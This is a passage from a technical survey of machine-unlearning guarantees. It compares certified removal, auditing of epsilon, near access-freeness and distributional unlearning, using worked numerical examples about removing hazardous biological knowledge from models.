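Hsu and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten images in slightly altered copies. They trained image classifiers, removed half of one class, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. For each forgotten image, they made 100 copies with small random changes and counted how often each model still gave the right label. The measure is a ratio:

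$$r = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model labels the altered image correctly}]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model labels the altered image correctly}]}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises altered copies of a forgotten image more often than a model that never saw the image. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it after changes too small for a person to notice.

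Some methods that looked good on ordinary tests did badly here. On a small version of CIFAR-10, one method misclassified 7.0% of the forgotten images, close to the retrained model's 8.3%, but its ratio stayed above 1 on altered copies. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent instead had a ratio below 1 even on unaltered images, and it misclassified 61% of them, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model.

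The experiments don't show that a valid certificate can fail, though the paper presents their results as a gap in certified unlearning. Altering an image and asking the model for its label is further processing of the model, so a certificate covers it. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the certificate allows the unlearning method to recognise altered copies up to about 1.65 times as often as retraining does, plus $\delta$, so a ratio modestly above 1 doesn't violate it. The experiments do show that matching the retrained model on the forget set is weak evidence of matching it on nearby inputs.

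Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement between the two models is "inevitable" for inputs with many dimensions. The theorem assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, which makes the result much less surprising. Hsu and colleagues also say that the models can't disagree if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, but this overlooks retraining noise. Two retraining runs have exactly the same distribution and can still produce different classifiers. A fair test would compare the unlearned model's ratio with the ratio between two retrained models.

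All the experiments used image classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave text generation as an open question. The natural counterpart for a language model would be a reworded hazardous question, but it is harder to decide which rewordings count as nearby.

### Auditing ε without the retrained model

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that guarantees measured against a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, because the evaluator doesn't have that model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this problem for small models. If a certificate holds, the models produced by unlearning two different forget sets must both be within $\varepsilon$ of the same reference, so they must be within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. An auditor can test the $2\varepsilon$ bound without knowing the reference.

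The auditor adds a random half of a pool of examples to the training data. The developer's method then unlearns those examples, and the auditor tries to guess from the finished model which ones they were. The auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the data, and practises on earlier runs of the same procedure. Perfect unlearning would make the guesses no better than chance. If they are reliably better, the auditor can calculate a 95%-confidence lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

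Methods without a valid certificate did badly on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. The table gives the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for a random forget set and for one drawn mostly from different classes than the retain set.

| Method | Random forget set | Mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
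| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing data. The proof of its guarantee assumes a convex loss, but the network's loss isn't convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a larger $\varepsilon$ for it than for any method without a claimed guarantee.

The bounds were smaller on text. For a small character-level network trained on Shakespeare, fine-tuning had the largest bound, 16.06, and gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17. Bounds above 50 appeared only on CIFAR-100.

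The two certified methods did far better. The bound for one version of Koloskova and colleagues' method was about zero at every setting, and the bounds for rewind-to-delete, the other method, were also very small. This is encouraging but doesn't confirm the certificates, since a weak auditor would also produce low bounds. The first bound stayed near zero even when the researchers set the claimed $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, where the certificate provides no meaningful guarantee. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the auditor fails to detect much of what remains.

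The comparison isn't quite like for like either. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, the auditor guessed about 3,000 individual images in each run. For the certified method, it had to identify which three of six large batches had been in training. By the paper's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 of those runs would have shown only that $\varepsilon$ was above about 3.2, so this audit could never have given the certified method a score of 80. Still, the method scored well below 3.2, so the difference is probably real.

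A bound of 80 on $\varepsilon$ makes the limit on harmful answers worthless, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the model still has. Weak traces of thousands of images can add up to a large $\varepsilon$, even if each trace reveals little about its image. Such traces matter a great deal for privacy. For hazardous knowledge, it matters more whether they add up to a usable answer, which the audit doesn't test.

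### Near access-freeness and its critics

A weaker kind of guarantee compares only what the models output. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one for copyright, which they call near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work $C$, they take a "safe" model trained without access to $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, answer $y$ and work $C$,

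$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

If we add up the probabilities of all answers that copy $C$, we find that the model copies at most $2^k$ times as often as one that never saw the work. This becomes a removal guarantee if we replace "copies $C$" with "gives the harmful answer". In the four-answer example, a model with $k = 1$ gives the harmful answer at most 10% of the time. For the original model, $k$ must be at least about 3.6, because it gives that answer twelve times as often as the retrained model.

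Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model without retraining once for every work. They split the data into two halves so that each work is in only one, and train a model on each half. For each possible answer, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose each model outputs a memorised text from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise behaves like the other. Neither text is likely under both models, so the combined model outputs neither. The value of $k$ for a prompt is at most $-\log_2(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answers. In this example TV is 0.5, so $k$ is at most one bit.

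This depends on keeping each work out of one half of the data. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear several times by splitting the data further, but hazardous knowledge may be spread over thousands of papers. Models trained on either half would then learn it, and the combined model often keeps an answer that both give. Vyas and colleagues also suggest training the safe model on a much smaller, carefully vetted dataset, which avoids the split.

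Near access-freeness does not constrain the weights. Vyas and colleagues accept this, and note that a model could store its whole training set and still satisfy the definition if it never output anything similar. That may be fine for copyright, but with hazardous knowledge, the guarantee allows the model to keep the knowledge as long as it doesn't output it, and no longer applies once someone fine-tunes the model.

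Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that the definition can fail even for copyright. One problem is that the guarantee covers one answer at a time. Suppose the safe model flips a fair coin, and the real model's coin is biased toward the next bit of a secret text. With $k = 0.1$, the real model can show the correct bit 53.6% of the time. One flip reveals almost nothing, but about a thousand flips reveal the bit with 99% confidence, and the user can then move on to the next bit. Cohen proves that for any positive $k$, some models satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set in this way.

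The other problem is that $k$ can vary with the prompt in the split-data method. Cohen constructs a training algorithm whose models recite a work they were trained on whenever a prompt describes its ideas. Only one of the two models has seen the work, and on that prompt it gives no other answer. The work is therefore the only answer the two models can share, even if the other model would almost never produce it. Scaling up the overlap makes the combined model recite the work every time. The value of $k$ becomes enormous on that prompt, but a user who looked only at typical prompts wouldn't see this warning.

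Both are contrived constructions, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in many natural settings. He also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that you can't defend copying a work by showing that you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The same objection applies to any claim that a model is safe because a retrained model would have been just as dangerous.

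Cohen's replacement compares whole interactions. A user who would rarely copy a work while using a model trained without it should also rarely copy it while using the real model, however many prompts they try. He proves that differentially private training achieves this if no copyrighted work has contributed to more than one item in the training data. The multiplier on the risk is roughly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the number of copyrighted works involved, so with $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works it is about 30 million. Cohen calls the result mostly of theoretical interest. Its condition on duplicates would be even harder to meet for hazardous biology, where many papers repeat the same facts in different words.

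## Why one reference cannot carry both claims

A developer can satisfy either claim perfectly without an unlearning method. Leaving the original model unchanged satisfies preservation, and replacing it with the retrained model satisfies removal. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes retraining as a trivial way to unlearn. It is trivial in principle, but few developers could afford it.

Neither the original model nor the retrained model satisfies both claims. In the four-answer example, the two models are 0.55 apart in total variation on the hazardous question. The unchanged original is therefore 0.55 from the removal target, and the retrained model is 0.55 from the preservation target.

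### How the distances add up

Let $O$, $R$ and $U$ be the answer distributions of the original, retrained and unlearned models on one prompt. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

$$\mathrm{TV}(U,O) + \mathrm{TV}(U,R) \ge \mathrm{TV}(O,R).$$

To prove it, let $A$ be the set of answers on which $O$ and $R$ differ most, which here contains only the correct answer. Going from $O(A)$ to $U(A)$ and then to $R(A)$ covers at least the whole gap between the two ends:

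$$\lvert O(A)-U(A)\rvert + \lvert U(A)-R(A)\rvert \ge \lvert O(A)-R(A)\rvert = 0.55.$$

Total variation is the largest gap on any event, so each distance in the inequality is at least as large as the matching gap on $A$.

A model within 0.05 of the original on this question must therefore be at least 0.50 from the retrained model. A better training method can't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on how $U$ was produced. The bound is also tight. A system that sends each question to the retrained model with probability $t$, and otherwise to the original, is $0.55t$ from the original and $0.55(1-t)$ from the retrained model. At $t = 1/2$ it is 0.275 from each, and it still gives the harmful answer 32.5% of the time.

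The inequality only sets a minimum, so a model can move away from the original without getting closer to the retrained one. This is a problem for definitions that use the original for both claims. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023), a survey, requires the unlearned model's output to be "significantly distinct" from the original's on the forget set and close to it on the retain set. On the hazardous question, a model that produces only gibberish is 0.99 from the original, so it would look more successful than the retrained model, which is 0.55 from the original.

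Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use distance from the original model to measure how much a model has changed, and distance from retrained models to judge whether the change is what forgetting would have produced. They trained ten image classifiers without one class, then compared the internal representations of unlearned models with those of the ten, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. For images of the forgotten class, another retrained model scored 0.80 and the original scored 0.58. After unlearning with SCRUB, a popular method, the classifier recognised none of those images and was 99% accurate on the rest, but it scored 0.52, so by this measure SCRUB had moved it further from the retrained models. This is a stricter test than comparing answers, though, because two models can have different representations and still give identical answers.

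### Log-ratios and KL divergence

Certified unlearning limits ratios of probabilities, and there the two budgets add. Take $\delta = 0$, and suppose that the unlearned model's probability for every answer is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon_O}$ of the original's and within a factor $e^{\varepsilon_R}$ of the retrained model's. Then

$$0.60 \le e^{\varepsilon_O}\,U(\text{correct}) \le e^{\varepsilon_O+\varepsilon_R}\times 0.05,$$

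so $\varepsilon_O + \varepsilon_R$ must be at least $\ln 12$, or about 2.48. If the removal guarantee has $\varepsilon_R = 0.5$, no preservation guarantee below about 1.98 can hold on this prompt.

The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues relies on the same addition rule. They warn that the rule works less well when $\delta$ isn't zero, because chaining two $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantees gives an additive error of $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$, which can be too large for their audit. That error makes little difference here. With $\delta = 0.01$ on both sides and equal values of $\varepsilon$, the two values must still sum to at least 2.41.

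KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The divergence from the original to the half-and-half system is 0.17 nats, and from that system to the retrained model it is 0.38 nats. Together these are less than half of the direct divergence from the original to the retrained model, which is 1.17 nats. A developer therefore can't subtract one KL budget from another to find what is left.

Pinsker's inequality gets around this by converting each divergence to total variation first:

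$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(U\|O)/2} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(U\|R)/2} \ge \mathrm{TV}(O,R).$$

The conversion works with either order of arguments. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* points out that it doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs, which matters for a language model because it has so many. If the divergence from the original model on the hazardous prompt is at most 0.1 nats, the first term is at most 0.22. The second term must then be at least 0.33, so the divergence from the retrained model is at least 0.21 nats.

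Pinsker's inequality is loose, and with the unlearned model first in both divergences there is an exact minimum for their sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\|O) + \mathrm{KL}(U\|R) \ge -2\ln\sum_a\sqrt{O(a)\,R(a)} \approx 0.495 \text{ nats}.$$

The model that reaches this minimum gives each answer with probability proportional to $\sqrt{O(a)R(a)}$. It gives the harmful answer 22% of the time, so even the best compromise by this measure isn't very safe.

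### From models to answers

A removal certificate applies to the random model that a procedure produces, whereas a preservation bound usually applies to the answers of one finished model. We have to express both distances in terms of answers before we can add them.

Fix a prompt, run the whole procedure, and sample one answer from the model that comes out. The probability of answer $a$, counting both sources of chance, is

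$$\bar U(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta_U}\big[\Pr(\Theta_U \text{ answers } a)\big].$$

Doing the same for training and retraining gives $\bar O$ and $\bar R$. A removal certificate also covers sampled answers, so it applies to $\bar U$ and $\bar R$ with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A preservation bound that holds in every run also applies to $\bar U$ and $\bar O$. For example, if each unlearned model is within 0.05 of its original, $\bar U$ is within 0.05 of $\bar O$. All three are distributions over answers, so the triangle inequality applies to them.

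Averaging over runs also deals with retraining noise, which could account for some of the distance between one original and one retrained model.

The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because two procedures can give the same answers on average even if one occasionally produces a model with all the hazardous knowledge. A conflict between answer distributions therefore proves a conflict between the guarantees on models, but agreement between the distributions does not prove that those guarantees are compatible.

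### Where the two references agree

The argument applies only to prompts that the original and retrained models answer differently. Removing papers on pathogens from the training data probably doesn't change the answers to most school biology questions, so on those questions an unlearned model can be close to both.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the *DUSK* benchmark around this case. They wrote five documents in different styles about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers twelve who appear in no other. If a developer deletes one document, a retrained model can still learn about the shared sixty from the other four, so ideal unlearning should keep those facts. But the retrained model has never seen the deleted document's exact wording, so the two references still conflict on a prompt that asks for its next line. Jeung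 and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods, which often damaged shared facts when removing the facts unique to the deleted document.

With hazardous knowledge, this kind of agreement isn't reassuring, because the shared facts may be the dangerous ones.

The references also agree about text that the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) added such text to the forget set and applied gradient ascent. There was nothing to erase, and the updates mostly damaged the model's general ability. The best unlearned model in that case is close to the original model. A method for classifiers in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) allows for this by leaving the network unchanged if the estimated difference between the two references is too small.

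### Averages over many prompts

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is hazardous, with the answer probabilities in the example, and the two models agree on the other 999. By the single-prompt KL bound, cutting the correct answer to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.70 nats on the hazardous prompt, and matching the retrained model's whole answer distribution requires 0.75. Averaged over all prompts, full removal produces a divergence of between 0.0007 and 0.0008 nats, which a developer could easily mistake for no change.

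So the average divergence can be small whether or not the harmful answer has been removed. A model that drifts by 0.0007 nats on every prompt, including the hazardous one, has the same average and still gives the harmful answer at least 58% of the time.

Averages are just as uninformative when the reference is the retrained model. The unchanged original has a total variation distance of 0.55 from it on one prompt and is identical on the rest, so the average distance is 0.00055. A developer who did nothing could report an excellent removal score. This limits how useful Dine and Furon's theorems are for rare hazards. The theorems bound the average KL divergence from an ideal retrained classifier, and Dine and Furon state that the bounds don't hold for each example. One theorem guarantees that, if certain estimates are good enough, the unlearned model is on average no further from the ideal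 than the original was. Here, the original starts only 0.00075 nats away on average.

It would be better to average over hazardous prompts for the removal claim and over ordinary prompts for the preservation claim. Even the average over ordinary prompts can hide large losses on some of them. *RA²* (2026) has examples of unlearned models that score close to the original on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, but drop more sharply on questions near the removed subject.

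### One set of weights

The triangle inequality allows a model to match the retrained model on hazardous prompts and the original on all others. But a real network has to produce both kinds of answer from the same weights, and two recent papers try to prove that this forces a trade-off.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, study image generators. They take the internal activations that lead a model to draw a horse, say, and estimate what fraction $\kappa$ of that region overlaps with those of other concepts, such as donkeys. If no prompt produces a horse with probability above $\varepsilon$ after unlearning, their theorem says that the activations for other concepts must move, on average, at least

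$$\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

from where they were in the original. $L$ limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. Eliminating the horse requires a shift of a certain size, and concepts that share the region shift with it. This depends on assumptions about smoothness that the researchers checked only empirically.

The experiments fit the theorem quite well. One method, STEREO, erased its targets almost completely but scored only 18 for preserving neighbouring concepts. Another, SEOT, scored 85 for preservation, but the erased concept came back for about a quarter of the prompts that hinted at it without naming it ("a jockey at the racetrack"). STEREO did the most damage when the target was a dog, with an estimated $\kappa$ of 0.89, and the least when it was a castle, with 0.27.

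Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, have a similar result for models that take both images and text. To lower a model's score on a concept from pretraining by $\gamma$, a developer has to give up at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

on other concepts. A bound of this form follows if forgetting that much requires the weights to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$, and if the original is near a peak of its score on other concepts, with slope at most $\varepsilon_0$ and curvature at least $\mu$. The cost is positive only when $\gamma$ is larger than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$.

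The original may not be near such a peak, judging by the paper's results. SCRUB cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of the forgotten concepts from 89% to 3%. The model's score on open-ended text questions about retained concepts rose from 59 to 74, presumably because SCRUB also trained it on similar questions.

Chew and colleagues also say that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing anything else, by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. That is true only if the model learned nothing else worth keeping during fine-tuning. In TOFU, the model also learned the retain set at that stage.

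### When removal looks like damage

Both theorems measure damage relative to the original model. A model trained without images of horses might also draw donkeys differently, and that difference would count as damage.

The same can happen with harmless questions near a hazardous subject. Suppose the original answers a question about weakening a virus for a vaccine correctly 90% of the time. The retrained model manages 80%, because some of the removed papers also taught ordinary virology. (These numbers are invented, but training on filtered corpora can show how large such losses really are.) A perfect removal would then lose 10 percentage points and look harmful. If the unlearned model manages only 65%, we can split the change in two:

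$$\underbrace{0.65-0.90}_{-0.25} = \underbrace{(0.80-0.90)}_{-0.10} + \underbrace{(0.65-0.80)}_{-0.15}.$$

The first part comes from the missing data, and the second comes from the unlearning method. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, count only the second part as collateral forgetting. They could do this because they used small image classifiers and retrained them. When they deleted the nines from a set of handwritten digits, gradient ascent did the most harm, relative to retraining, to the digits most like a nine. They also proved for linear regression that the extra error on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one.

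*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models and cites Dolgova and Stich's theory in support. But it measures degradation by how much the unlearned model's answers differ from the original model's, so its results combine both parts. If retraining also causes the largest changes near the forget set, which seems likely, a perfect removal would produce the pattern too.

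Figures in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2025) come close to demonstrating the error. The paper's "over-unlearning" score compares a model's predictions on slightly altered images from the forgotten class with the original model's predictions, after the forgotten class is removed from the latter and the rest are rescaled. A higher score means a larger difference, which is supposed to indicate more damage. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.24, worse than seven of the nine existing methods tested. Yet on test images from the retained classes it was slightly more accurate than the original, at 94.7% against 94.0%. Boundary Expand had the best score of the nine, 0.10, but an attack using five forgotten images brought its accuracy on the forgotten class back to almost 100%. The same attack got the retrained model to only 59%.

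Some of that 0.24 may be retraining noise, especially since Ha and colleagues chose alterations meant to fool the original model. A second model trained on all the data might have scored badly too, but they don't report that comparison.

They use the original because they consider retraining a limited standard for removing a whole concept. For someone who relies on the vaccine answers, the fall from 90% to 65% is a loss of 25 points whatever caused it, and the original is the right model to measure it from. But the unlearning method shouldn't be blamed for all 25 points, because retraining from scratch would have lost 10 of them.

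## Guarantees that use two references

The usual way out of this conflict is to choose the reference by prompt, using the original model for ordinary prompts and the retrained model for hazardous ones. The unlearned model then has a single target for each prompt $x$:

$$\text{target}(\cdot\mid x)=\begin{cases}\text{original}(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is ordinary,}\\ \text{retrained}(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is hazardous.}\end{cases}$$

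*The Erasure Illusion* builds a similar split into its definition of unlearning. An unlearned model should predict the forget set about as well as a model that never trained on it, and should perform as well as before on the retain set. (The definition also asks for "no discernible knowledge" of the forget set, which is a stricter demand if the retrained model can work out some of it.)

Researchers don't always keep to the split when they score their results. *Cascade* (2026) lists the original and retrained models as references, but describes success on the forget side as a large reduction in recovered text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses an AI judge that gives higher scores to answers that differ notably from the original model's. Neither measure shows that a model is close to the retrained one.

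### Sorting the prompts

Someone has to decide which prompts are hazardous, and missing a hazardous prompt does more harm than mislabeling an ordinary one. Suppose the unlearned model matches its assigned reference exactly, but the sorting rule misses one hazardous prompt in ten. With the numbers from the four-answer example, the average rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 10.5%, and a user who finds the missed prompts gets the harmful answer 60% of the time. If the rule labels an ordinary prompt as hazardous, the user gets the retrained model's answer, which is probably about the same as the original model's. This is a reason to label doubtful prompts as hazardous, although each one adds to the part of the claim that is harder to check.

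In practice, developers mostly sort training data and hope that the model's behavior on prompts changes accordingly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* that developers aren't given a forget set and a retain set. They usually have one bad output and a huge corpus. The method computes how each training example would change the model's weights and compares this with the change from the bad output. Examples that would change the weights in nearly the same direction go into the forget set, and those that would change them in nearly the opposite direction go into the retain set.

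Examples between the two thresholds go into neither set, so a claim about those sets has no reference for them. A small change in the query can also move examples close to a threshold to the other side. Liu and colleagues add randomness to the comparison to smooth this out. Surprisingly, they report a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than with sets drawn from correctly labelled data. If this result holds up, the best examples to train on may not be the ones the claim should cover, and a developer would need a separate rule for sorting test examples.

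Errors in sorting training data hurt both claims. A forget set that includes text the model never learned causes damage, and *Confess What You Know* shows that an incomplete one leaves memorised text behind. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests a method that depends on an attribution classifier. The method's overall score fell when the classifier made more mistakes, but it was still fairly high at 88% classifier accuracy.

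### Dual-use questions

Even a good sorting rule doesn't determine how to treat a question that belongs to both groups, such as the vaccine question. The original model answers it correctly 90% of the time and the retrained model 80%. Suppose a claim allows a divergence of 0.01 nats from the original and 0.02 from the retrained model, with the unlearned model as the first argument of both divergences. Under the original's limit, the unlearned model's rate of correct answers can fall to about 85.5%, and under the retrained model's limit it can be as high as about 87.6%. Any rate between these two satisfies both limits, so the developer can put this question in both groups.

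No model can meet the same tolerances on the pathogen question in the four-answer example, because it would have to answer correctly at least 53% of the time to stay close to the original and at most 9.9% of the time to stay close to the retrained model. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same words, and the model would give both the same distribution of answers. The developer has to either give up one of the two guarantees on this prompt or use something other than the text, such as the user's identity, to decide who gets which model.

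Sorting prompts one at a time also misses questions that are hazardous only in combination. If someone splits a dangerous request into ten ordinary ones, the guarantee uses the original model as the reference for each, so the unlearned model can answer all ten and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Distributional unlearning

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, give a formal definition with two references, but they apply it to training data instead of models. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of unwanted data, $p_2$ the distribution of data worth keeping, and $p$ the distribution after someone has edited the dataset. The edited data satisfy $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-distributional unlearning if

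$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha \quad\text{(removal)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(preservation)}.$$

The $\varepsilon$ here is a limit on KL divergence and is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of a certificate. The distribution of the edited data, $p$, is the second argument in both divergences because $\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|p)$ is the extra log-loss from using $p$ to predict samples of $p_2$.

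To see how the two numbers trade off, take three bell curves (Gaussians) with the same width. The KL divergence between two of them is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. Write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_2)$. If $\alpha$ is at most $K$, the developer can simply use the retained distribution, with $\varepsilon=0$. A larger $\alpha$ requires moving past the retained mean, on the side away from the unwanted data. The smallest possible cost is

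$$\varepsilon=(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{K})^2,\qquad \alpha\ge K.$$

With $K=4$, removal at $\alpha=4$ is possible with $\varepsilon=0$, and removal at $\alpha=9$ requires $\varepsilon=(3-2)^2=1$. The table also shows the effect of deleting some of the unwanted data from a dataset that starts with equal amounts of wanted and unwanted data. As in the paper, we fit a single Gaussian to the remaining data.

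| Edited data, with $K=4$ | $\alpha$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the unwanted data deleted | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| All of the unwanted data deleted | 4.00 | 0 |
| Mean moved past the retained data | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting unwanted data can't produce the last row, because the mean of any mixture lies between the means of its parts. A developer would have to delete good data as well, or add artificial data.

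Allouah and colleagues mainly want to know how little data a developer can delete. Their rule deletes the unwanted samples that are least like the retained data. The 2026 version of the paper, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, justifies this with the finding that a small subset often accounts for most of a domain's influence. That seems optimistic for some domains. In a dataset of online comments, they treated comments containing any of five profanities as unwanted and retrained a toxicity classifier after each round of deletion. Its ability to recognise such comments hardly changed until they had deleted about 80% of them. The rule also looks like a poor fit for hazardous biology, because it keeps the papers most like ordinary biology, and those probably include a lot of dual-use material.

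### What the definition measures

Neither condition refers to the original model. Preservation means closeness to the retained data, so an unedited dataset can fail it, as in the first row of the table, where $\varepsilon$ is 1. Deleting all the unwanted data counts as perfect preservation, even if the model learned something useful from those data.

The toxicity experiment is an example. When Allouah and colleagues deleted every profane comment, the classifier's performance on the remaining kinds of comment dropped sharply. They take this as confirmation of the frontier, but by their definition, full deletion leaves exactly the retained distribution and causes no loss. Their other explanation, that profane comments contain information that helps with the rest of the task, is more convincing. The drop is only visible in comparison with the original classifier.

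Removal in this definition means being far from the unwanted data, whereas the removal claims discussed so far require closeness to the retrained model. The preservation condition is more like those claims, because the retrained model would train on the retained data. Meeting this condition also achieves much of the removal. In the Gaussian case, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is always at least $\sqrt{K}-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so with $K=4$, a preservation limit of 0.04 guarantees an $\alpha$ of at least 3.24.

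A strong guarantee about the edited data may not carry over to a model trained on them. Allouah and colleagues consider an ideal predictor, one with the lowest possible log-loss on the edited data. On unwanted data, its loss exceeds the best achievable by at least $\alpha-\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the part of the divergence that comes from which questions appear, as opposed to how the data answer them. Suppose the edited corpus consists of ordinary questions plus one hazardous question per million, with its answer unchanged. Then $\alpha$ is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8 nats, and $\varepsilon$ is about one millionth. Although both values look excellent, the whole 13.8 nats comes from the rarity of hazardous questions, so $\delta_1$ is also 13.8 and the guaranteed extra loss is zero. The ideal predictor would answer hazardous questions as well as before. A real model would learn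 less from so few examples, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

### When removal goes too far

The removal condition sets a minimum distance but no maximum, so a developer can always score better by moving the model further away. Moving it too far can expose the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. A model that gets 0% on hundreds of four-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%, must be detecting the correct answers and avoiding them. Anyone can recover an answer from such a model by asking the question repeatedly and noting which option never comes up.

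More often, unlearning that is too strong or goes on too long makes the model's output meaningless, whatever the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) analyses models damaged this way, which had stopped responding to any of the words in the prompt. It attributes this to the training penalty, which applies to whole passages and so also teaches the model to ignore the many ordinary words around the target knowledge. Experiments that include a retrained model can measure this kind of over-forgetting directly.

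Requiring closeness to the retrained model avoids the problem, because it limits how far the unlearned model can deviate from the retrained model in either direction. If the retrained model answers a hazardous question correctly 5% of the time, a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, with the unlearned model as the first argument, allows the unlearned model to answer correctly between about 1.3% and 9.9% of the time.

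### The same idea as a hypothesis test

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace KL divergence with a guessing game. An examiner gets one sample and has to decide whether it came from the distribution $P$ or the distribution $Q$. A stricter examiner wrongly rejects $P$ less often but misses $Q$ more often. The trade-off function $T(P,Q)$ gives, for each rate of wrongly rejecting $P$, the lowest possible rate of missing $Q$. High values mean that the two distributions are hard to tell apart. With $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ as before, their definition requires

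$$T(p,p_1)\le f_d \quad\text{(removal)},\qquad T(p,p_2)\ge f_c\quad\text{(preservation)}$$

at every error rate. The benchmarks $f_d$ and $f_c$ are trade-off functions that the developer chooses. A natural choice is a pair of Gaussians with means $\alpha$ standard deviations apart for removal, and $\varepsilon$ apart for preservation. The edited data must then be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted data as the first pair, and at least as hard to tell from the retained data as the second.

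For Gaussian data the frontier is now a straight line,

$$\alpha=\Delta+\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the unwanted and retained means, and all three quantities are in standard deviations. This is the same frontier in different units. When $K$ is 4, $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. The point that cost 1 nat before now has $\varepsilon=1.41$ and $\alpha=4.24$, and half the square of 4.24 is 9.

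The new units make it easier to judge whether the extra removal is worthwhile. With only retained data, an examiner shown one sample can tell edited from unwanted data 92% of the time. Moving out to $\alpha=4.24$ raises this to 98%, but it also raises the examiner's success rate at telling edited from retained data from 50% to 76%. Pandey and Kulkarni call keeping only the retained data suboptimal, because a small preservation loss permits more removal. But if the goal is to match the retrained model, keeping only the retained data is exactly right, and the extra removal is an error.

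The stronger reason to prefer their version is that the KL divergence can be large even when almost all the unwanted data remain. Suppose someone deletes a distinctive 1% of the unwanted data so thoroughly that nothing like it remains, and keeps the other 99% unchanged. $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p)$ is then infinite, which satisfies any $\alpha$, but the total variation distance between the edited and unwanted data is only 0.01. The hypothesis-testing definition requires a distance of at least 0.38 even at the modest benchmark $\alpha=1$, so this edit fails. Pandey and Kulkarni prove that their conditions imply the KL version with matching tolerances, and the example shows that the reverse isn't true.

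The framework also handles several unwanted populations, each with its own benchmark, which would suit a developer concerned with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If a dataset combines independent kinds of data, such as text and images, their guarantees can be combined. The overall Gaussian distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, so preservation distances of 0.3 for text and 0.4 for images give 0.5 overall.

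Pandey and Kulkarni assume that every sample is already labeled as unwanted or retained, and acknowledge that finding all the unwanted samples may be difficult. Like Allouah and colleagues, they prove bounds on the loss of an ideal predictor trained on the edited data, but they don't claim a formal deletion guarantee for an actual trained model. A developer would pass the selected data to an unlearning method and need separate evidence that the method worked.

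### A two-part claim for the four-answer example

A developer could use two references for models as follows. The tolerances are only illustrations.

| | Preservation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The original model | The retrained model, averaged over several training runs |
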